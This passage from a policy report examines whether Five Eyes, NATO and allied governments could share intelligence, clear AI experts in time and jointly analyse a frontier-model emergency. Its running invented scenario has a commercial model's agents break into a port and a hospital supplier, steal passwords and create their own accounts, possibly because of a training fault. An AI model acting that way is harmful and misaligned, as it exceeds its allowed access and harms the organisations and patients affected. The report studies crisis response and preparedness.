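These are only three cases in forty years, and two rest on press reports. They are weak evidence that sharing would fail in an emergency, when every member would have strong reasons to cooperate. But confidence in the partnership seems to have fallen. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes American allies as reassessing their intelligence needs and vulnerabilities and tending towards greater autonomy.

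### A bill about spies' and soldiers' AI

The first serious proposal for the five countries to work together on AI came from the US Congress, where the Republican Mike Gallagher and the Democrat Ro Khanna introduced the Five AIs Act in November 2023. Gallagher said he wanted to stop adversaries, "particularly the Chinese Communist Party", from turning AI into a weapon (DefenseScoop, *New legislation seeks to help Five Eyes alliance jointly accelerate artificial intelligence*).

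The US Congress bill *H. R. 6425 (Five Eyes countries AI initiative)* (2023) would have required the defense secretary to set up a working group within 90 days and run it until September 2028. The group would have compared the AI systems that the five countries use in defence and intelligence, and helped those systems work together. Its members would have planned joint research and purchases, and shared results with other American allies as far as they could agree to.

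Some of this would have been useful preparation for an AI emergency. The group was to develop a strategy for testing AI systems on the countries' combined data, classified and unclassified, and to study the risks of running several AI systems in tandem. Officials who had done that work would have known one another and had some practice handling secret test results. The bill also left each country in control of the technical knowledge it produced, which might have made allies more willing to contribute.

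But the sponsors were concerned with AI as a tool for governments. The bill did not mention failures of commercial models, and it created neither a duty to report incidents nor a team to investigate them. The defense secretary was to encourage members of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council to take part. These officials oversee the five countries' intelligence agencies, so they would be good at asking whether an agency was using AI lawfully, but they would be an odd choice to investigate why a model was stealing passwords.

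The House referred the bill to three committees, and it never became law.

### Advice from the cyber agencies

The five countries' cyber security agencies have been more productive. In April 2024 they jointly published guidance on deploying AI systems securely, and in May 2025 several of them published advice on protecting the data used to train and run such systems. Both documents are for organisations that use AI. A hospital supplier that had followed them would be harder to attack, but neither was meant to help governments investigate an attack.

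On 22 June 2026, the heads of six agencies issued the public warning to business leaders mentioned earlier. There were six because the United States had two signatories, NSA's cybersecurity director and the acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Muncaster (2026), in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, called it a "rare call to action".

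In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the six agency heads predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. They added that "the timeline is not years, it is months." This is a joint assessment of a sort, because all six put their names to the same forecast, which is more than the institute network has done about any danger. But they published no evidence for it, named no model and did not say how confident they were.

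The rest is practical advice. Leaders should:

- expose fewer systems to the internet
- install security updates faster
- deal with old systems that no longer receive updates
- restrict and check who has access to important systems
- rehearse their response to a breach.

The agency heads acknowledged that "these actions are not new" but argued that AI had made them urgent, because attackers now need less time to exploit a flaw once someone discovers it.

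That seems right, and advice that sounds obvious can still prevent an emergency months later. WannaCry spread even though a fix was already available. In the invented case, stronger access controls might have kept the agents out of the port, where they had created their own accounts.

The statement would be much less useful during an emergency. It includes no signs that a technician could use to recognise an AI agent in the network, and no instructions on where to send evidence. The signatories praised the way they share cyber threat information and called on industry to work with them, but announced no new arrangement for doing so. A joint warning on Wednesday morning would need a specific instruction that all six agencies had checked. They have shown that they can agree on a text, but not how quickly.

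### What ministers agreed in Sydney

Two months later, the five countries' home affairs, interior and security ministers met in Sydney. The UK government's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) lists AI and national security as one of their five priorities. The ministers promised much less on AI than on some of the other priorities, according to the full text in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026).

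| Priority | What the ministers said they would do or had done |
|---|---|
| Terrorism | Assess emerging threats together, including the radicalisation of young people online |
| Major events, such as the Olympics | Work more closely on intelligence before events, threat assessment and disruption |
| Online scams | Share information and work with countries where the gangs operate |
| AI | "Discussed" which features of a model may call for more government scrutiny; shared lessons from national exercises; committed to work more closely with industry |

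On terrorism, the ministers agreed to "joint assessment", which is what governments would need once they had pieced together the three intrusions in the invented case, but on AI they only had a discussion. Officials could use agreed criteria for worrying models to decide when to start calling one another, but the communiqué contains no criteria and does not commit the ministers to producing any.

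The exercises are more encouraging. Each government had apparently run its own tabletop exercise on an AI crisis, and the ministers compared what they had learned. Australian officials may therefore know, for example, which decisions confused the Canadians. But separate exercises do not test whether officials can reach their counterparts abroad at night, or whether a marking on one country's report prevents another from using it. A joint exercise would reveal these problems, but the ministers did not announce one. They also did not set up a body to analyse AI incidents.

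They committed to cooperating with industry, including by "enabling timely access to frontier models" to support innovation and strengthen cyber security. It is unclear who would get this access. A cyber agency that uses a model to find flaws in its own country's software has different needs from an investigator trying to reproduce an attack, who may want an older version of the model with its safeguards switched off, along with the developer's logs.

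The ministers also described the risk mainly as "malicious actors" using AI, which is natural for ministers responsible for police and borders. That description fits the invented case only if someone turns out to have caused it deliberately. An agent that steals passwords because of a fault in its training would fit better under the ministers' broader mention of "public safety".

### How much of this is crisis analysis?

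Almost all of the public record of Five Eyes work on AI is advice or discussion. The guidance and the June statement were for organisations that need to protect themselves, and the one attempt to create a standing AI group failed in Congress. The comparison of national exercises in Sydney is the closest to crisis preparation. Nothing published shows the five governments jointly analysing an AI incident as it happened.

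This finding is weaker than it would be for the institute network, which publishes most of its work. If NSA and GCHQ had spent the summer studying how AI agents break into networks, they would have kept their reports secret. The five countries' agencies constantly exchange intelligence, and the six heads presumably based their forecast on some shared evidence, so we can't conclude that Five Eyes does no analysis of AI threats. But outsiders have no grounds for assuming that it could analyse a frontier model's behaviour in detail during a crisis, and the people known to have that skill mostly work elsewhere.

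Britain and Canada have started to connect AI institute cooperation with Five Eyes intelligence sharing. Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced in October that their AI institutes would continue to cooperate and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The two governments also plan to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting, so a finding from UK AISI could reach Ottawa over a secure network, with a marking that Canadian officials already understand. Canada's institute would still need someone with the clearance to read it. In the invented case, the logs would be in the United States, which is not part of the agreement.

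## How does NATO share secrets and respond to crises, and what has it done on AI?

The Netherlands, which holds the intercept in the invented case, is one of 29 countries that belong to NATO but not to Five Eyes. NATO's ambassadors work in one building in Brussels and can meet within hours. But members share secrets with the alliance more cautiously than Five Eyes partners do with one another, and any NATO member can block a decision.

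### Who may see a NATO secret

NATO's security policy sets four levels of classified information, defined by the harm that disclosure would do to the alliance as a whole.

| Level | Likely effect of disclosure | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|
| COSMIC Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage | Needed |
| NATO Secret | Grave damage | Needed |
| NATO Confidential | Damage | Needed |
| NATO Restricted | Harm to NATO's interests or effectiveness | Not needed, but readers must have a work reason and a briefing |

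Under an agreement signed in 1997, each member must protect a NATO secret at its marked level, use it only for the purposes of the alliance's founding treaty and get the originator's consent before showing it to anyone outside the alliance. NATO's security policy also requires the North Atlantic Council (the standing council of ambassadors), or a body acting for it, to approve any release to a non-member. If a report combines material from several members, each of them has a say in whether it is released.

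If the Dutch gave their intercept to NATO on Tuesday night and marked it NATO Secret, a British or Polish official with the right clearance could read it as soon as her work required it. Japan would have to wait for Dutch consent and a NATO decision, even though it has an agreement with NATO on protecting each other's secrets. Giving NATO a copy wouldn't affect Dutch rights over the original, so the Dutch could still send it straight to Japan, and probably would if they were in a hurry.

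The classification level also affects where officials can store and analyse material. Computertrends' *NATO hledá rychlejší cestu od cloudu k rozhodování* reports that NATO allows commercial cloud services to hold Restricted material but not Secret. About 80% of NATO's administrative and operational work is at the Restricted level, according to Dylan Browne, who runs its communications agency. If the developer handed over its logs and NATO marked them Restricted, investigators could search them in a commercial cloud. Adding the Dutch intercept would make the file Secret, and it would have to move to NATO's own machines.

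Senior officials find these limits frustrating. Browne called current policy one of the main obstacles to moving Secret data to the cloud, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *كيف يعيد «الناتو» تشكيل بنيته الرقمية لمواكبة الذكاء الاصطناعي والتهديدات السيبرانية؟* (2026). In November 2026 Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads the modernisation of NATO's forces, said that the alliance had the technology it needed but could not share classified data at scale. He suggested that AI could mask the sensitive parts of a file so that allies would pass on only what an operation required, according to Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament*. This would amount to an automatic tear-line, which could save hours on Tuesday night as long as the suspect model was not used to write it.

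### Why members hold back

NATO depends on the intelligence its members choose to contribute. It collects little itself, mainly with surveillance aircraft and drones, and unlike UKUSA, it has no rule that members must share intelligence without being asked.

One reason for caution is that a report sent to 32 governments is only as safe as the least careful of them. NATO has had serious leaks. Rainer Rupp, who spied for East Germany, worked at NATO headquarters from 1977 and copied documents up to COSMIC Top Secret. Herman Simm, a senior official responsible for protecting NATO secrets in Estonia, passed them to Russia until his arrest in 2008. An American official with a sensitive source might reasonably prefer to tell the British and Dutch governments directly.

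Members also have different interests. A government that buys Russian gas or competes with the developer's home country may read a report with its own advantage in mind. Since contributions are voluntary, a country can contribute nothing and still receive much of what the others provide.

In December 2026, Browne was still asking members to share more. He wanted them to share the readiness of their armed forces and their view of what was happening and why, according to ECO's *Agência digital da NATO subiu despesa com tecnologia em 30%* (2026). An Amazon executive who appeared with him reassured the audience that national secrets would stay national, while countries could share things like logistics reports. Under that approach, countries would keep secrets like the Dutch intercept to themselves.

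Members do share more when they think the danger is great enough. In late 2021 the United States and Britain gave NATO unusually detailed warnings that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, but some allies, including France, remained doubtful. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, later said French intelligence had expected Moscow to hold back because an invasion would do Russia too much harm. The allies had mostly seen the same troop build-up but disagreed about its purpose. An AI emergency could easily produce a similar argument. If Britain told the Council that one model was behind all three intrusions, but kept UK AISI's test results to itself, some ambassadors would wonder how Britain knew.

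### Consensus and Article 4

NATO makes decisions by consensus, without a vote. Any member can block a decision by objecting, whether it is about the wording of a statement or sending troops. For routine matters, the chair circulates a text with a deadline, and the text passes if everyone stays silent until then. This can be quick when the text is uncontroversial, but a single letter of objection stops it.

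In February 2003 Turkey feared that a war in Iraq would spill over its border and wanted NATO to begin planning Turkey's defence. Belgium, France and Germany objected because they thought planning would imply that war was inevitable. Members broke the deadlock about a week later by moving the decision to a committee on which France did not sit. Kárpátalja.ma's *Rutte* reports that Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said in December 2026 that members had no consensus on shooting down Russian drones and aircraft that entered their airspace. Members have discussed Russian aircraft for decades, but most have never discussed what to do about a runaway AI model.

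Starting a discussion is much easier. Under Article 4 of the founding treaty, the members consult whenever one of them believes that its territory, political independence or security is under threat. The Council must then discuss the problem but need not decide anything. By September 2025 members had used the article nine times. The Council met on the day Russian drones entered Poland that month. Nine days later Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace, and the Council took four days to meet.

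Article 4 would suit the invented case because it depends on a member's opinion and does not require an attacker. Article 5, the promise of collective defence, requires an armed attack, and on Wednesday nobody knows whether there has been any attack. The Dutch could ask for consultations that morning, and by the afternoon 32 ambassadors could have heard what the Dutch, British and American governments were willing to share. Victims in other NATO countries might recognise their own problem in the description.

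A joint statement naming a cause would take longer, because some governments would want to blame a hostile state, others would not, and the American ambassador might resist any wording that blamed an American company. Technical staff would not have to wait for an agreement. NATO's cyber defenders and their national counterparts exchange signs of an attack, such as suspicious internet addresses, on a shared platform, and they could post the rented server's address there.

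### The bodies that might help

The Joint Intelligence and Security Division, which began work at NATO headquarters in 2017, would be the natural place for a joint assessment. Its civilian and military analysts work together on reports for the Council, using material that members supply. If the Dutch sent their intercept and the British described what UK AISI had found, the division could compare the two. But there is no public sign that it employs people who test frontier models, so it might have to accept the British findings without checking them.

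One of two newer arrangements for dealing with cyberattacks is the Integrated Cyber Defence Centre, which members agreed in 2024 to create at NATO's military headquarters in Mons, Belgium. It brings together NATO staff, national experts and people from industry to tell commanders about threats and weaknesses, including those in civilian infrastructure that the armed forces depend on. The centre would probably be interested in the Dutch port, because armies move equipment through ports, but perhaps not in the hospital supplier.

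Under NATO's virtual cyber incident support scheme, launched in 2023, a member under serious attack can ask for help, and other members can offer their own experts, who work mostly remotely. It is the closest thing NATO has to a pool of emergency staff, but contributions are voluntary and the scheme has no published response time. An expert in ordinary intrusions could help clean the port's network, but it is unclear whether anyone on call could explain why the agents were there.

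Rutte may have had something more ambitious in mind in December 2026, when he said NATO was setting up a centre to combine members' experience of cyberattacks and hybrid threats (hostile acts short of war, such as sabotage) into a full picture of what was happening and what might come next. It is unclear how the new centre would relate to the one in Mons.

Other bodies focus more on expertise than on emergencies. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn does research and training, and is best known for a manual on how international law applies to cyber operations. Its member countries run and fund it outside NATO's chain of command, and some of them, such as Japan, are not in the alliance. Membership gives Japanese officials useful contacts in Europe, but the centre does not respond to incidents. The Science and Technology Organization coordinates several thousand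 scientists from member and partner countries. Some of them presumably understand language models well, but its research groups commonly work for up to three years, and nothing public suggests that a victim could call on them overnight.

NATO members set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022 to help NATO and national armed forces use AI responsibly. Its first task was to develop a certification standard for their projects. If a model misbehaved, the board's members could explain what a trustworthy military system should look like, but they have no known authority to demand a company's logs or investigate a commercial product.

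The last of these bodies, the Euro-Atlantic Disaster Response Coordination Centre, is the most practical. It has handled floods, earthquakes and other civilian emergencies since 1998, and has staff on duty day and night. An affected country lists what it needs, the centre passes the list to members and partners, and they offer what they can. If the agents shut down the hospital supplier and wards began running out of medicine, the centre could find replacements even if nobody knew whether the cause was a criminal, a foreign state or a fault in training.

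### Albania in 2022

The best-documented test of how NATO helps a member after a cyberattack came before the Mons centre and the support scheme existed. On 15 July 2022 attackers destroyed and encrypted files on Albanian government systems, and the government took its online services down. Most public services had recently moved online, so citizens could no longer do much of their official business. Investigators later found that the attackers had been inside the network for about 14 months.

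| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-July 2022 | Albania hires Microsoft to investigate; the FBI also helps |
| 7 September | Albania blames Iran and breaks off diplomatic relations; Washington supports its finding |
| 8 September | The North Atlantic Council condemns the attack |
| 9 September | A second attack hits Albania's border-control systems |
| March 2023 | US Cyber Command announces that a team has been searching Albanian networks for intruders |

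Albania asked Microsoft and the United States for help. Both sent people, and they provided most of the technical help that is publicly known. The Council issued its statement 55 days after the attack. It offered support in strengthening Albania's defences, but only acknowledged that Albania and other members had blamed Iran. Edi Rama, the prime minister, considered invoking Article 5 and decided against it.

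The delay was partly Albania's choice, since it could have asked for Article 4 consultations in July. Investigators also needed time to gather evidence, and a hasty accusation against Iran might have been worse than a slow one. But technicians needed help long before governments were ready to assign blame. In the invented case there may be nobody to blame, so a response that waited for attribution might never begin.

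The attack came only 16 days after NATO leaders agreed at a summit in Madrid to build a shared ability to respond to serious cyberattacks. That became the support scheme a year later, so Albania might get organised help faster today. Its experience still suggests that a small country in trouble will call the Americans first, especially if an American company makes the software, as is very likely with a frontier model.

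### What the exercises have tested

According to Computertrends, Browne told an audience that NATO holds about 200 exercises a year, from staff discussions to deployments on land, at sea and in the air.

The exercise most like an AI emergency lasted three days and took place in Bydgoszcz, Poland, at a centre that NATO runs with Ukraine. *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, describes how NATO teams defended an invented country, Perantsa, against attackers played by Ukrainian specialists. The attackers caused power cuts, flooding and a banking failure, and used AI to write social media posts telling the population that its government could not help.

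The NATO teams successfully defended the infrastructure in two of the three scenarios, but only narrowly. Lieutenant Colonel Yvonne Rotter, who runs the German armed forces' digitalisation centre, thought the Ukrainians were faster, more creative and better at using AI. She also found that ministries "work beside each other but not with each other". Some participants joined remotely from their home countries and struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones.

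This was a small problem compared with what London, Washington and Tokyo would face. Wednesday morning in Tokyo is Tuesday evening in Washington, so one team would be starting work as the other went home. A shared log and a fixed time for handovers would help, and neither requires a security clearance. FDD recommends more frequent practice under these conditions, which seems sensible. However, its diagnosis rests heavily on one officer's impressions. AI's main role in the exercise was also to produce propaganda for a human enemy, and nobody had to work out whether a model was acting alone.

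Cyber Coalition, NATO's flagship cyber defence exercise, is much larger. It has brought together more than 1,300 defenders from members, partner countries and the European Union to practise a joint response to attacks on critical infrastructure. People who have taken part would know whom to call at the port operator's national cyber agency. The 2026 edition began in Estonia on 27 November, according to TASS's *NATO regards cyberspace as theater of war against Russia* (2026). TASS is a Russian state news agency, and the Russian academic it quotes portrays the exercise as preparation for attacks on Russia. The Tallinn centre also holds an annual exercise in which teams protect thousands of systems against live attacks.

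The same centre brought AI agents into its Crossed Swords exercise in November 2026. More than 250 people from over 40 countries took part, according to Teige (2026), in *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill*. Kovacs (2026), in *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, describes it as training for offensive operations. Participants built and tested their own agents, with an emphasis on keeping humans in charge. This is good preparation for recognising an agent's activity inside a network, since someone who has watched her own agent steal passwords will be quicker to suspect another. But unlike the participants, who knew who had launched the agents and could presumably stop them, the investigators in the invented case don't know who launched the agents or how to stop them.

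Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber matters, wants preparations to include realistic exercises in sharing information and providing extra help in a crisis. The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026) reports that he said this at a conference with the cyber industry that November. A useful first exercise would include an AI developer holding logs that three governments want.

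### A strategy for using AI

NATO's first AI strategy, adopted in October 2021, set six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Governability is the most relevant to an AI emergency, because it means that people should be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. But the principle covers systems that NATO or its members use, so it would not help stop a commercial model that someone else is running on a rented server.

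Members revised the strategy in July 2024, after ChatGPT and similar systems had changed what most people meant by AI. They gave more attention to generative AI, which produces text, images and code, and to its use in disinformation. They also called for testing across the alliance through a network of test centres. These centres could one day give NATO some of the AI institutes' skills, but their purpose is to help armed forces adopt AI that works. The published summary contains no procedure for responding when someone else's model fails.

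### What leaders agreed in Ankara

By the time NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, frontier models had become a source of tension between allies, mainly because the US government controlled who could use the most capable ones. Yet an official expected the closing statement to mention AI and cyber only briefly, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, said allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they have no consensus, and she expected them to talk informally instead.

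The official was right. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, NATO's leaders say they are "adopting powerful AI models" and developing a shared cloud for military operations. They mention cyber once, in a list of assets that support NATO's other forces. They do not commit to reporting AI incidents to one another or assessing them jointly.

DCU's *Don't Look Back in Ankara* (2026) points out that the whole text has only six clauses, compared with nearly forty points in the 2024 declaration. Such a short statement leaves out much of what NATO does, so the omission of AI emergencies is weak evidence about what officials may be preparing. It does mean that officials have no public instruction from their leaders to prepare for one. NATO's own list of the summit's announcements (2026) puts technology under innovation and weapons, with more than $40 billion over five years for defence against drones.

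### What NATO does with AI itself

NATO has adopted AI quickly. Its Maven Smart System, which connects command systems across the alliance and can run different companies' models, reached full technical operational capability in June 2026. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) also reports that NATO's security accreditation board has approved the system for the alliance's classified network. Commanders can use it to interpret large amounts of military data. Analysts might also use it in an AI emergency, if they had the developer's logs and knew what to look for.

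NATO also uses frontier models to defend its systems. In November 2026 the American developer OpenAI announced that it was giving NATO's core institutions access to its advanced cyber security models through Daybreak, a programme for vetted defenders. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text, in a month. Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026) reports that France's cyber agency and national agencies in Germany and Poland also have access.

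NATO's spending on cyber defence has risen tenfold, according to an official named Browne, who did not say over what period (DiMolfetta and Konkel, 2026, *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says*). His agency had about 300 unfilled technology jobs and a staff of roughly 4,500, so it may have few people to spare in an emergency.

NATO members differ widely in what they could contribute. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from an Estonian research centre, describes Europe's adoption of military AI as uneven. Роюк's *РФ ухвалила рішення про ескалацію гібридних атак проти країн НАТО* cites an unnamed senior official who says NATO is now rolling out help for members without access to frontier models, so that they can protect their networks and fix flaws quickly. If that happens, more governments will have staff who know these models from daily use.

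Being able to use a model doesn't give NATO's defenders everything they would need to investigate it. They can ask an OpenAI model to find a weakness in a server, and could perhaps try to reproduce some of the agents' behaviour, but nothing in the announcement gives them another customer's logs or a version without its safeguards. If the suspect model were also protecting their own networks, they would have to decide whether to switch it off, possibly when they needed it most. Ellermann-Kingombe seems to have considered a related problem, because he told the November conference that the alliance must be able to withstand disruption to its AI tools.

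NATO's later steps have been similar. On 18 November 2026, it presented its first strategy for next-generation communications networks, which includes AI as one way to make them more secure. Five days later, Rutte called for people to keep control of decisions they make with AI's help, as Cotidianul's *Inteligența artificială schimbă regulile războiului* reports. None of this is a public plan for analysing an AI emergency.

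Officials may also start by wrongly assuming that people are behind an AI-driven attack. When a journalist asked Browne how many such attacks NATO was seeing, he gave no figure and said it was hard to tell human attackers from those using agents. He added that people were ultimately behind the tools, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. That is usually true of cyberattacks, but in the invented case investigators first need to find out whether it is true.

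## Can the people with the expertise be cleared and connected in time?

To find out whether a person is directing the agents, the three governments would need people who understand the model and people who can read an intercept. Few people can do both, and most people who understand the model work outside government.

The developer's engineers would be the most useful. They know how the company trained the model, they can match the messages on the Japanese disk to the company's logs, and they have tools for examining the model's internal calculations. But they also have an interest in finding that the model was not at fault. Testers at UK AISI and CAISI know this model less well, but they have tested its rivals and have no product to defend. Independent evaluators could also help. METR, for example, was one of the outside groups that investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software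 company Hugging Face in July 2026. University researchers developed many of the methods for looking inside models, though often on smaller models that anyone can download.

Intelligence analysts could trace who rents the server and judge whether a foreign service is paying for it. They are the only people on this list likely to hold high clearances.

There appear to be no public figures on how many AI specialists hold clearances or are foreign nationals. About 984,000 employees of American contractors are in the government's continuous vetting programme, which checks records for new problems, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site. That number indicates the system's capacity, but not how many of those people could work out why a language model is misbehaving. UK AISI's job advertisements have typically asked for a basic background check and eligibility for a counter-terrorism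 check, and only some roles have required higher clearance. The developers recruit worldwide, so a team of their best engineers would probably include several nationalities.

### What one government accepts from another

Under clearance reciprocity, one government accepts another's vetting decision instead of repeating the vetting. Among the Five Eyes countries, the home government usually gives an assurance that the person is cleared. If GCHQ sends an analyst to NSA, British officials confirm that she holds Developed Vetting, the British clearance for regular access to Top Secret material, and the Americans do not investigate her finances again. In NATO, each member vets and certifies its own nationals, and the other members rely on that certification for access to NATO secrets. Separate agreements cover members' own national secrets.

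NSA could accept the British analyst's clearance and still refuse to show her the intercept. She must also need the information for her work, and the release markings must allow her to see it. Much signals intelligence is also held in compartments, each with its own list of readers and its own briefing.

Agencies can add their own conditions. The CIA gives applicants a polygraph test, according to a former CIA official in Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, and it might hesitate over a visitor who had never taken one. Even agencies of the same government do not always accept each other's clearance decisions. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, considers the data on this reciprocity between American agencies too unreliable for proper oversight. In one review, two of the five agencies it analysed had not reported how often they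 found people ineligible for reciprocity.

Reciprocity is fast when it works. Moving an already vetted person to a new post within the US Defense Department takes up to two days, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees American vetting.

None of this helps someone who has no clearance for another country to accept. The United States generally grants clearances only to its citizens. A foreigner with rare skills can get limited access to material up to Secret, but not to intelligence reports. Britain gives more weight to residence and normally expects several years of it, so that investigators have something to check. Suppose the engineer who knows the model best is an Indian citizen who moved to San Francisco two years ago. Her company trusts her with the model's weights, the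 numbers that determine how the model behaves, which are probably the company's most valuable secret. Under the normal rules, the United States could not show her the intercept, and Britain would struggle to vet her.

### How long vetting takes

UK Security Vetting, which carries out the checks for most of the British government, aims to finish 85% of Security Checks, the level for regular access to Secret material, within 25 days. Its target for Developed Vetting is 85% within 95 days. It used to miss these targets badly. In April 2022, it completed only 7% of Developed Vetting cases on time, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*.

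Performance has since recovered. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told MPs in November 2025 that the agency was meeting all its targets, according to *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records. In April 2026 he said this was still true but declined to give detailed times, according to the same site's *Defence* (2026). The targets are therefore the best public guide to how quickly Britain clears people, although the agency can meet them even if 15% of cases overrun.

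The American figures are more detailed and considerably worse. In the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the projected time for the fastest 90% of cases between April and June 2026 is 146 days for high-risk posts, which include those needing Top Secret clearance, and 82 days for moderate-risk posts, which include those needing Secret. ClearanceJobs reports that, across all cases, employees of defence contractors waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 for Secret. More than half of the 243 days went on adjudication, in which officials make a decision after the investigation is finished. A government in a hurry could presumably shorten that stage most easily.

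Clearance is not quick in other allied countries either. A Secret clearance in Australia took 70 days over the 12 months to November 2026, according to the country's vetting agency (AGSVA, 2026).

### A two-week emergency

Suppose the emergency in the invented case lasts 14 days. On Wednesday, day 2, officials submit forms for everyone they want to bring in.

| Route | Time needed | Done by |
|---|---|---|
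| Moving an already vetted person within the US Department of War | Up to 2 days | Day 4 |
| US permission to start work, moderate-risk post | 11 days | Day 13 |
| US permission to start work, high-risk post | 24 days | Day 26 |
| British Security Check (target) | 25 days | Day 27 |
| US moderate-risk post, including Secret (fastest 90%) | 82 days | Day 84 |
| British Developed Vetting (target) | 95 days | Day 97 |
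| US high-risk post, including Top Secret (fastest 90%) | 146 days | Day 148 |
| US Top Secret, contractor staff (all cases) | 243 days | Day 245 |

Only two of these routes would produce anyone before the emergency ended. One relies on people who already hold a clearance. The other is a preliminary decision that lets a new recruit start work while vetting continues, but the council's report does not say that it gives access to secrets. The first British Security Check would come through almost two weeks too late, and the developer's engineer would get her Top Secret clearance about eight months after the attack, if she were eligible.

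Small mistakes would also add days. American investigators send back 2.9% of applications, for reasons such as missing fingerprints, and each one takes an average of 12.5 days to correct. If an engineer made an error on Wednesday's form, most of the emergency would pass before anyone began to investigate her.

These times are all for routine cases. Governments would surely handle urgent cases first, but it is unclear how much that would help.

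### Short cuts

The best-documented recent case of hurried British vetting is that of Peter Mandelson, a former minister whom the government announced as its next ambassador in Washington in December 2024. Investigators began his Developed Vetting three days after the announcement and finished in 36 days, including Christmas and two interviews, according to the prime minister's statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 20th April 2026* (2026). He was on the priority track, which takes about 25 people a year, and a Foreign Office official felt pressure from the prime minister's office to be quick, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Interim Permanent Under-Secretary at the FCDO* (2026). The vetting still took more than twice as long as the emergency in the example.

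But Mandelson did not have to wait for the result. The Foreign Office gave him a "Fit and Proper Person" exemption, which let him see information up to Secret before he was cleared. He had received highly classified briefings case by case before the vetting started, according to testimony that an MP quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Peter Mandelson* (2026). British officials can therefore show secrets to someone without clearance if they are determined to.

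After Mandelson's case, officials might be less willing to grant an engineer an exemption. Mandelson got his as a member of the House of Lords. UK Security Vetting recommended refusing him clearance, but the Foreign Office granted it, and the prime minister sacked him in September 2025 over his links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. UK Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026) shows that the government will not say how many exemptions it granted in 2025. The government has commissioned a retired judge, Adrian Fulford, to review the vetting system, according to the *Vetting Review Terms of Reference* (2026).

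A less controversial option already exists under British rules, which let people with a Security Check see Top Secret material occasionally, under supervision. If the engineer at UK AISI has that clearance, GCHQ could sit her beside an analyst on Tuesday night, provided it was also willing to brief her on the compartment.

American presidents can grant access fastest. In January 2025 Donald Trump authorised interim Top Secret access for incoming officials, including to compartmented information, for up to six months. He could presumably do the same for a list of engineers in an afternoon. The risk is that people keep temporary access after the reason for it has ended. One of his aides reportedly worked in the White House for more than a year without completing the normal process.

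For a single briefing, the US may not need to clear the experts at all. A 2009 executive order lets the head of an agency disclose classified information to people who are otherwise ineligible, if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Temporary clearances are another option, which the FBI used in 2013 to brief scores of bank executives about attacks on their banks' websites.

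This would be enough if an analyst only needed to ask an engineer, "These messages shorten the word 'password' in an odd way. Does your model do that?" It would be much less useful if the engineer had to spend four days searching raw intercepts on a classified network.

Governments could avoid delays by vetting people before an emergency. An AI researcher who already had clearance could start work within days. Governments have built reserves like this for other purposes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, takes part-time secondees from industry, and in 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve officers, including one from OpenAI, to advise it on technology. There seems to be no public reserve for AI emergencies. Setting one up would be hard because researchers change jobs often, their knowledge of particular models dates quickly, and some would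 refuse to let a government check what they publish. Most foreign researchers would still be ineligible for clearance in the United States.

### Civilian testers in classified rooms

The United States has done the most to bring AI testers and cleared officials together. Alongside the institute network's first meeting, it announced a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. The body that is now CAISI chairs it, and the first members came from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments, including NSA and ten national laboratories. By May 2026 the task force included more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Members work together to develop tests, attack models to find weaknesses and assess national security risks.

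That month CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before and after release, including in classified environments. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none.

In the invented case, this could save days. CAISI could ask the developer for a version of the model without safeguards. NSA staff could tell cleared testers which systems the agents had attacked, so the testers could check whether the model attacked copies of those systems in the same way. But British, Dutch and Japanese officials do not appear on the public list of members, so they would have to wait for whatever the US government chose to send them.

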